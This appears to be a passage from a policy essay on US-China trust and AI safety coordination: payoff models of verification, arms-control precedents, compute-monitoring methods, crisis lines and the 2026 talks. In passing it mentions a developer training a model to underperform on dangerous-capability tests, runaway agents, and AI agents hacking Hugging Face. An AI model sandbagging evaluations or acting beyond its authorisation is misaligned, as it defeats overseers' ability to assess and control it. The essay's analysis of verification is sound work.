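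Trade secrets hinder sharing even when the tester isn't a competitor. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what independent evaluators could publish about their models. If they had it, a Chinese developer would see only the findings the companies approved, and might reasonably suspect that the worst ones were missing.

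Competition law is another obstacle, because it may prohibit companies from agreeing to hold back a product. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver.

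Exchanging safety information is legally easier than agreeing to slow down. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination in September 2026. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says the companies didn't need a waiver to work together on safety and compares their contacts to those between airlines.

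Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption to remove the doubt. It would let AI companies tell each other about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. American companies could warn each other about a runaway agent without fear of a lawsuit. A Chinese developer running similar agents would need the same warning, but the bill treats Chinese developers as one of the threats.

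## Can verification replace trust?

Verification can replace much of the trust that rivals would otherwise need to limit AI development, but not all of it. Governments still have to allow the checks and trust the inspectors and their equipment. In late 2026, inspectors could confirm that a known data centre was switched off, but they had no finished tool for confirming what a working one was doing without also learning its secrets.

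### How detection lowers the trust threshold

In the earlier payoff table, each state gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0, and the rival gets 3 in the trust dilemma or 5 in the prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose inspectors have a 3/4 chance of catching a cheating state before it gains anything. If they catch it, the other state starts racing too and both get 2.

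A state that holds back while its rival cheats can now expect 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 0 = 1.5, up from 0. In the trust dilemma, the cheat can expect 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 2.25, down from 3. If p is again the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is at least as good as racing when

4p + 1.5(1 − p) ≥ 2.25p + 2(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ 2/9. The trust threshold has fallen from 67% to about 22%.

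Verification turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Cheating is now worth 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 5 = 2.75, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Restraint is the better choice when trust exceeds 2/7, or about 29%, whereas without inspections no amount of trust was enough.

| Chance of finding cheating in time | Threshold, trust dilemma | Threshold, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
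| 0% | 67% | Out of reach |
| 25% | 55% | Out of reach |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 75% | 22% | 29% |
| 90% | 10% | 11% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections that find less than a third of cheating achieve nothing, because a state still does better by cheating than by keeping to the agreement. The level of trust needed for cooperation reaches zero only if detection is certain.

False alarms push the threshold back up. If two honest states face a one-in-four chance that a false alarm will end their agreement, the value of mutual restraint falls from 4 to 3.5, and the threshold in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 29% to 40%.

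### Why rivals often refuse inspections

Rivals use verification less than these benefits would suggest. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) summarises an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. An inspector who sees enough to be sure that a state is complying may also see weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later war. In the payoff table, mutual restraint is worth only 2 more than mutual racing, so a state would refuse inspections if exposing its secrets would harm it by more than 2. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating but does less harm than that.

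In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but on-site visits gave foreigners a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and as Daley points out, neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

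Daley considers a modest AI agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Even this could be hard to verify, because software that gets better at spotting cheating in a data centre's records also gets better at working out what the developer is building. A state might therefore respond to a better detector by handing over fewer records. Opponents at home could then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access to the other side. A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would also have no reason to declare a run in advance.

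### A treaty on missiles and a treaty on germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 shows that rivals can sometimes accept extensive inspection. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could visit declared sites at short notice until 2001. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) call this verification extremely intrusive.

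American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Utah. Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The first stages of the two missiles looked much the same, so the Americans had the right to X-ray missiles leaving the plant. In March 1990 the Soviets shipped some missiles without X-rays because the two sides disagreed about how to operate the machine, but they soon settled the dispute.

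Openness and security conflicted less than usual in this case, because a government gives up little by revealing the location of a missile it is about to destroy. The ban was also total, so a single missile was a violation and inspectors didn't need to count them. But relations between Washington and Moscow were improving quickly, so the inspections alone don't explain the ban's success.

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute that the two sides could not settle. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and in January 2019 displayed parts of the missile system to show that its range was under the limit. The United States pointed out that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it, and withdrew that August.

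The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, then built a huge secret weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some American scientists found plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

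Washington had not relied on Moscow's word for much, so misplaced trust does not fully explain its mistake. President Nixon had already given up America's biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military value. The United States expected to lose little if the Soviets cheated, so its threshold in the model was low. Part of its mistake was underestimating how dangerous the weapons could become.

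The lack of inspections also left the Soviets wrongly believing that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed this.

Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections wouldn't reliably catch cheats and could expose secrets about biological defence and drug development. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, which is worse for biological weapons than for missiles because a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory.

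### Finding the chips

The largest AI data centres are as hard to hide as missile factories, but the same chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a prohibited model.

Most proposals therefore start with the chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an international agency that would check how countries regulate their own developers. Countries that took part would be rewarded with access to advanced chips. Panda warns that people writing about AI often confuse this kind of inspection with arms control. The IAEA uses inspections to check that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, while in arms control rivals check each other.

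The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds about fourfold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility.

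The draft initially gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and also lets the United States and China gather their own evidence. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations of chips would be enough, because each country would assume the other was hiding some.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide checking such a treaty into three parts: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that monitored ones aren't used to break the rules. They expect tracking to work for now, because very few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing them, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Governments could halt production as a last resort.

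Finding hidden chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to their owners, but it has matched only 15% of them to specific buildings using public sources. It was looking only for large sites, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better. The main difficulty is that small sites look ordinary, as Koopmanschap and Barten show.

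| Computing power, in H100s | Electricity | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. These results apply only if the owner isn't hiding anything. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with the power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which could become a problem well before satellite detection does.

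The problem gets worse as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continues, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four, which would almost fit in one shipping container. Their draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, which the coalition would police through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This would be much more like searching for a secret germ laboratory than watching a missile factory.

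### What a known data centre is doing

Governments could send inspectors to known data centres now. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds no technical obstacle to physical inspections. Checking roughly where a chip is would also be fairly cheap. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that American export controls could provide a trial of such methods before they are needed for an AI agreement.

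Other methods look less reliable once someone has a reason to defeat them. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the owner isn't trying to disguise it, but nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion. Tamper-resistant counters that record how much work a chip has done would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, according to estimates that Ansari cites. If chip companies started at the end of 2026, the counters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature.

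*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design, which would seal each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processor could certify that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign these certifications. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early ones may be less secure. They also doubt that the device could easily certify that a model lacks dangerous skills, because a developer could train the model to do badly on the test.

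Engineers have begun to build simpler systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Devices record the traffic on the network cables, and checkers can repeat some of the work elsewhere to see whether the results match what the owner declared. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such checks and publishes its findings, including the failures. These experiments are useful, but one rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

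The choice of rule also affects how hard compliance is to check. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that many researchers want to start by verifying that chips only run approved, finished models. This kind of verification could support a complete pause in training. If a rule allowed some training within limits, inspectors would have to check the training itself, which is probably harder.

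Companies could also report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and serving customers, and let auditors check the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of slowing AI short of switching off the chips would depend on such reports, since a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. But Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think the basic version is too easy to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses to make AI more capable from 66% to 20%, a change large enough to detect despite that error.

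In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly concluded that the available verification methods vary in maturity, and that the United States and China will need more research and testing to identify arrangements they can both accept (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*).

Until better verification tools are ready, a strict agreement could rely on switching chips off, which inspectors can check in person. But that would also stop permitted uses, and few governments would agree to it.

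### Where trust comes back in

Inspectors may also be working for someone else. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Any country that remembers this will want to know who the AI inspectors are. There are few obvious candidates. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that responsibility for evaluating advanced models is unsettled in Washington and that Beijing has no clearly empowered evaluator. The people who best understand large training runs mostly work for the companies that the inspectors would visit, or for their competitors.

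Hardware can reduce the number of people a government has to trust, but the government still has to trust whoever makes the hardware. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments, first jointly with West German intelligence and later alone. The buyers had thought a supplier in a neutral country was safe. Beijing's worry about hidden switches in Nvidia's chips would apply even more strongly to a device designed to report on its owner.

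Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting all sides monitor the supply chain. That would help a lot, but a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so inspectors would also have to take some devices apart. Ansari argues that tampering doesn't have to be impossible, as long as it always leaves evidence.

Governments also have to decide what a suspicious finding means. A government that trusts its rival has good reason to ask for an explanation first, while a distrustful one may start racing to build advanced AI. Verification therefore works best between governments that already have some trust in each other. Governments with less trust can compensate by agreeing in advance on what counts as a serious breach and where to discuss doubtful cases, as Daley recommends.

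### Crisis lines that work and lines that nobody answers

A crisis line is a more modest substitute for trust. It lets a government explain an accident before its rival reacts, but it doesn't limit or verify what either side does.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The next year the two governments set up a teleprinter hotline. It proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, American aircraft flew towards the area, which the Soviets could easily have misread. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to help the ship.

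But a fast channel does not guarantee candor. President Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and considered the reply dishonest. In April 1986, Washington learned about Chernobyl from Sweden rather than from Moscow, even though the hotline existed.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks, and their officers met every year to discuss complaints in private. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

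The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union needed little trust, because each captain wanted to keep his own ship safe and could see at once whether the other was following the rules. But it couldn't stop a government that wanted a collision, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

American calls to China have often gone unanswered. When a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach senior officials. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Beijing had also cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after the speaker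 of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and didn't agree to resume them until November 2023.

Distrust is part of the reason calls to China on crisis lines can go unanswered. Chinese officials have long suspected that these lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and they would rather those operations stopped altogether. But Beijing also withholds contact to show displeasure, and Chinese officers may not dare to speak to foreigners before their leaders have agreed on a position. More trust between the two countries wouldn't give those officers permission to answer.

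*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by the American research institute IAPS, recommends adapting the defence telephone link and other existing channels for incidents involving military AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026, and the same habits could affect that channel too. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in the hours leaders take to decide what to say. It would help if both governments gave technical staff standing permission to pass on basic facts, and tested the line regularly, as Washington and Moscow tested theirs.

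### Acting at home without an agreement

The United States and China could also make AI safer without promising each other anything. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Each country would test and regulate its own systems for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. They would still talk, mainly to share ways of testing for dangerous capabilities and warnings about new threats. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests sharing a technique if it would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

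Sheehan considers trust between the US and China unrealistic and unnecessary. American officials shouldn't simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously. But a long technical conversation tends to reveal whether the other side has thought hard about the problem, which is some evidence of what it will do. Without such conversations, each government will assume the other is ignoring safety to win. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends regular meetings between government experts, and warns against turning them into a negotiation.

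This approach works for safeguards that benefit the country that adopts them. Suppose a safeguard reduces expected harm by 2 at home and by another 2 in the rival country. If adopting it means giving up other benefits worth 1, each country should adopt it whatever the other does, so trust is irrelevant. If it means giving up benefits worth 3, neither country will adopt it alone, although both would be better off by 1 if both did. Testing models for dangerous skills and securing them against theft probably belong in the first group. A long delay in building a more powerful model while a rival carries on is far more likely to belong in the second.

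Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. In that case, the two governments will need a binding agreement before the best tools for verifying it are likely to be ready.

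## Has distrust held back government talks on AI safety?

Distrust has limited but not prevented AI safety talks between Washington and Beijing. The two governments agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024, when American hostility to China was at its peak. They agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, less than three weeks after the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Conflicting interests and disorganised governments explain much of the delay between the two agreements. America's recent dealings with its allies also suggest that more trust wouldn't have been enough.

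### Geneva and the sentence on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

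The United States wanted to discuss the technical risks of advanced systems, while China wanted to discuss export controls, which since October 2022 had barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. The United States would not negotiate about those controls. Other disputes made a second round less likely. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

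Yet on 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, credits the Geneva talks with this agreement.

The Lima statement needed very little trust. A government that keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons loses little by promising to do so, even if its rival is lying, because it would hardly want to respond by handing its own weapons to a machine. The statement has no means of verification and doesn't cover AI that analyses warnings of an attack or recommends a response. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. According to the same newsletter, he would rather bring in Britain, France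 and Russia, and work out detailed ways to assess and control the risks.

The agreement in Lima did not lead to restraint elsewhere. On 2 December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to the fast memory that AI chips need. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons.

### The pause of 2025

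President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. That spring the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%. In July the White House published an AI plan that told officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that govern AI. Three days later China's premier proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

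The two governments held no formal talks on AI risks that year. The new administration showed little interest in discussing AI safety with anyone, including governments it had no reason to suspect, so distrust may not be why the talks didn't happen.

### Beijing, New York and Washington

The talks revived when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. He said talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took 18 weeks to start.

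On 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, and its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that export controls on chips were not up for discussion. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive", but Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted the proposal.

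Xi arrived in Washington three days later for a state visit. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two presidents had finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement. But the White House announced that day that the two countries had established a dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed this on the 26th. The announcements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost identical. The American one refers to "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI, and promises another exchange "by November 2026", where the Chinese one has "in November 2026". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

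Washington and Beijing had agreed on a channel, but not on how it would work. Eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not reveal who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the main open question was who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. Beijing insisted on reciprocity so that Washington could not define the threshold alone.

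Bessent had presented the channel as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty, but people close to the Chinese negotiators wanted firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for November. The two countries would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do about a country that failed to report. This agenda doesn't fit the idea that the Chinese government is too suspicious to commit itself, although Beijing risks little by asking for strict rules before anyone has negotiated them.

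The plan also leaves out the companies, as Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If an AI agent goes wrong at an American company, its engineers will probably know first, but the channel connects only the two governments. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was easy to achieve but that the governments might not use it effectively.

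### What happened in November?

By the end of November, neither government had publicly confirmed a formal round of talks that month. On 10 November Bessent said that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that officials had held technical conversations but had nothing to announce. "That's still a work in progress," he added, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The two governments may have decided that the technical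 conversations were enough, or they may have missed the date.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts of what they agreed differ. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that both had accepted that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. It doesn't mention a military agreement, the dialogue or the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails",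 which Xinhua doesn't mention either.

If Bessent is right, the two countries have extended the principle of the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all major military action. But Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how the agreement would work. Requiring only that people be "involved" is also a weak rule. According to a CNN investigation summarised by Huxiu, American forces prepared in spring 2026 to board a Chinese cargo ship because a chatbot had wrongly reported that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, and stopped after a senior analyst checked the report. People were involved in both starting and stopping the operation, so the rule would have made no difference.

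### The accusation of copying

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before the New York talks, the National Security Agency and two other US government agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. Beijing called the accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok.

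The alleged method is distillation, the same kind of imitation that OpenAI and Anthropic may fear from each other. American companies had complained about Chinese distillation before. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Outsiders can't easily check such claims. A single question from a distiller may look like any customer's, and only the American company can see the pattern across thousands of accounts that reveals the distillation. Washington is asking Beijing to accept evidence that Beijing can't inspect, and China's safety pledges put Washington in a similar position.

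If the accusation is true, the distillation may have broken a company's terms of service, but Beijing had made no agreement with Washington to prevent it. The copying would still be a reason to doubt any deal that relied on Beijing to police Chinese companies when they could profit by cheating. It would be a much weaker reason to doubt that Beijing would warn Washington about a runaway agent, since China would want help stopping the agent.

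### Is China right to suspect containment?

Chinese experts often suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, one of the scholars quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, favours exchanging incident reports and testing methods. But she writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services and the movement of researchers.

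American officials have given her some grounds for this. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar argument in his September essay calling for a slowdown, writing that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger".

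A Chinese official who concludes from this that Washington wants both safety and a lasting lead is right. Reassurance would do little to change that official's mind unless American policy changed too. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem.

These suspicions didn't stop the talks. China sent its vice-premier to New York despite the accusation of copying, and Xi received Trump warmly in the same week as the new chip restrictions. In August 2022, by contrast, Beijing cancelled military talks over a visit to Taiwan. The 2026 talks went ahead partly because the two governments left their worst disputes off the agenda. That protects the dialogue but makes it less useful to Beijing, which wants access to chips more than advice on testing.

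### Did trust come first?

The timing of the talks suggests that trust between the two publics did not drive them. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked in 2024, the year of the Geneva meeting and the Lima statement. By 2025, attitudes on both sides had softened, but the governments did not talk about AI at all that year.

The agreements of 2026 fit the theory better. By then public hostility had eased further in the United States, the two countries had a tariff truce, and relations between their leaders had improved. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But the American agencies that accused China of copying did not share this warmth, nor did the department that restricted its access to chips.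 A handful of meetings is too little evidence to tell how much trust matters, but it does show that two governments can agree to warn each other while parts of each deeply distrust the other.

Experts disagree about whether trust has to come first. Chen expects substance "only after mutual trust is built". Sun told Lim and Kok that an alert mechanism doesn't need strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. They may both be right, because they have different agreements in mind. Sun is talking about contact points and emergency procedures, while Chen mentions distillation and the use of AI in weapons, where a country would lose much more if the other cheated.

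### Fear of new capabilities

The American position changed greatly between early 2025, when the administration dismissed worries about AI safety, and May 2026, when Bessent counted AI talks among the three most important achievements of the Beijing summit. AI had become better at hacking in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Mythos only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. During the Beijing summit, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential Beijing think tank, cited Mythos as evidence that the risks had become a global issue. In July OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, so both governments had a recent example of these risks when they met in New York.

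Fear of this kind helps coordination by giving both sides more to gain from it, even though it makes neither more trustworthy. In May, for example, Bessent said he was concerned that criminals or terrorists might get powerful models. Washington and Beijing would both be targets, and each could want a warning from the other without believing the other means well.

The summit schedule is another possible explanation. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November and planned a fourth meeting in December, and they needed something to announce at each one. Chen made this point about farm exports in Shenzhen, telling Ng that both sides might want to start with something relatively easy. A dialogue with no published agenda and a channel with no published staff look like they were created to give the leaders something to announce.

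Both explanations are probably partly right. The Americans raised the subjects that had recently frightened them, such as cyberattacks and misbehaving agents. But the agreements came at summits, and work between summits was slow. Huxiu suggests that CNN's report about the Chinese ship, published on 18 September, led to the incident channel. The dates are suggestive, but neither government has connected the two. Nikkei had reported earlier in September that Washington planned to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, so the ship can't have put AI on the agenda.

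Fear can also make rivals compete harder. Bessent responded to the danger of Chinese models by insisting on a larger American lead, which gives China another reason to catch up.

### Divided officials and mismatched delegations

In Geneva, the American delegation included many technology specialists from the White House and the State Department, while the Chinese delegation was led by a diplomat responsible for relations with North America. The Americans could ask detailed questions about model testing, but the head of the Chinese delegation was better placed to discuss relations between the two countries. By 2025 the US administration had changed, and the Americans who had led the meeting had left their posts.

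The delegations were better matched in 2026, since Bessent and He are both senior economic officials with direct access to their presidents. After 28 months without a formal session, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel within a week of the New York talks. This suggests that the earlier mismatch had mattered, though it may just mean that both presidents now wanted an agreement. Neither Bessent nor He is an expert on AI, however, and trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions. If they treat a warning about a dangerous agent as a concession, they may hold it back until they get something in return.

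Washington also remained divided. Bessent and Rubio described the same talks differently on the same day. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had voiced different views on chip restrictions, though Bessent later played this down. In China, no agency had publicly taken responsibility for the incident channel, according to Huxiu. A Chinese official who receives a warning may therefore need to ask several ministries before answering.

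### Conflicting interests

Trump doesn't appear to want talks on limiting AI development, so disorganisation is a poor explanation for their absence, though it can explain why a hotline takes months to set up. After agreeing to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

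Trump's reason would hold even if he trusted Xi not to cheat, because a president who values a lead above mutual restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma. Xi's position also suits China's interests. A country that is slightly behind gains more from limits on the country ahead, as long as they don't stop it from catching up, and Beijing has objected to measures that might do that.

Distrust probably does the most harm to agreements that go further than a hotline but stop short of limiting development, such as agreements to exchange testing methods or define serious incidents. Both governments say they want these. Neither would give up its lead or its chance of catching up by agreeing to them, but each could reasonably worry about what the other would learn.

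### Can a divided country keep a promise?

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a serious agreement on AI would have to last longer than that.

In *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), Duke University political scientist Rachel Myrick argues that extreme partisanship weakens three advantages democracies have traditionally had in dealing with other countries. The first is that their policies stay fairly stable because parties compete for voters in the middle, which changes when politicians appeal only to their own side. The second is that their threats and promises are credible because voters and opponents can punish a leader who bluffs. This credibility weakens when voters excuse their own side's leaders. The third is that they are reliable partners because a new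 government usually keeps its predecessor's commitments, which is less likely when it can gain support by undoing what the last one did.

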